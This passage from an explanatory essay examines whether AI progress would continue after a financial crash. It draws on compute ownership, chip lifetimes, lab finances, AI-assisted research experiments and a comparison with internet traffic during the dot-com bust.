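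AI help would partly offset a freeze in compute even if its effect were below the 15% threshold. As a rough illustration, an effect of 9% per point is 60% of the threshold, so it would offset about 60% of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A β of 1 would then behave like a β of 0.4, and algorithms would improve about 10-fold over three years instead of 4.8-fold. The time horizon would nearly triple instead of doubling. If the effect per point passed 15%, algorithms could keep improving faster and faster on existing machines, even after a funding collapse.

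There are reasons to doubt that it will pass 15% soon. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while humans continued to make gains. AI agents may also be better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, than at judging which new idea deserves a large experiment. They also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a laboratory short of compute would have to choose between the two.

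### What would soften a crash

A crash in share prices would not remove the chips companies already own. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. When the number of chips triples in a year, two thirds of them are less than a year old at the end of that year, so most would keep working for at least two more years. About a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet operating, and companies could still have switched it on after a crash.

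The leading laboratories could also use a larger share of the chips. Other companies use much of the world's AI compute today, and a crash would probably make that compute cheaper to rent. A laboratory can also move its own compute between uses. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. It could have trained a much larger model on the same machines, but its algorithms would have improved more slowly.

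A sudden loss of compute is less likely because five profitable companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If investors stopped lending to them, they could still spend what their businesses earn. But their infrastructure spending has been growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations has grown by about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. On those trends, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

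If these companies could spend only that cash, their spending could still grow by 23% a year. With chips improving 1.5-fold a year, their purchases of compute would grow about 1.85-fold a year, which is well below the recent 2.5-fold growth but far from a halving. Losing outside finance would cause the collapse in the first illustration only if the companies also chose to cut spending or earned much less.

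Either could happen. Amazon had little cash left after investment even before the summer. The Next Web (2026) reports that this figure fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier. FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, new shares and leasing. The companies also earn some of their money by renting computers to AI laboratories, which would have less to spend after a crash.

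The laboratories themselves have much less protection. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors fund most of the laboratories' spending. OpenAI uses up cash almost as fast as it earns revenue, so it would have to cut its spending by almost half to live on revenue alone. It would have to shrink its research or its computing, but it would still have far more of both than any laboratory had in the 1990s.

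Governments could rescue research groups more easily than they could replace private spending on compute. Replacing half of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 would take about $360 billion, while DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $1 billion over ten years. A modest public programme that paid for people and for time on existing machines could still greatly influence the direction of research, as Canada's support for Geoffrey Hinton's small group did in the 2000s.

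Chinese laboratories might keep going if the crash were mainly American. Haigh reports that AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea during the American winter of the late 1980s. But Chinese laboratories have less compute than American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap suggests that China could not quickly take over the growth in compute, although this compares single sites rather than each country's total capacity.

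Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run or modify them, and they would remain available if their developers went bankrupt. In cybersecurity, the best of them trail the best closed models by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. Researchers without much money would therefore start from a level close to today's best, whereas researchers who lost their Lisp machines around 1990 often lost the software that ran on them too. But they would still need compute to train better models.

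### The dot-com comparison

People who expect AI to survive a crash often point to the internet. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet and telephone companies failed. Internet traffic kept growing. Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota estimated the monthly traffic on the main long-distance networks in the United States:

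| End of year | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 |

Internet traffic doubled each year through the worst of the dot-com crash. Its growth slowed to 50–60% a year later in the decade, long after share prices had begun to recover, so traffic growth did not rise and fall with share prices.

These figures are good evidence that use of a technology can keep growing after investors have lost money on it, but weaker evidence about capability. The closest equivalent to internet traffic is the amount of work people give to AI systems, which could also keep growing even if the best models were no better than today's.

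The internet also had long-lasting spare capacity, which AI lacks. During the boom, telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, so traffic could grow for years without much new digging. AI chips, by contrast, wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and better models have so far needed many more of them.

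The buildings, power stations and grid connections that AI companies are constructing will last longer than the chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. After a crash, a later owner could reuse this infrastructure instead of starting again. That would make a recovery cheaper, but the owner would still have to buy newer chips.
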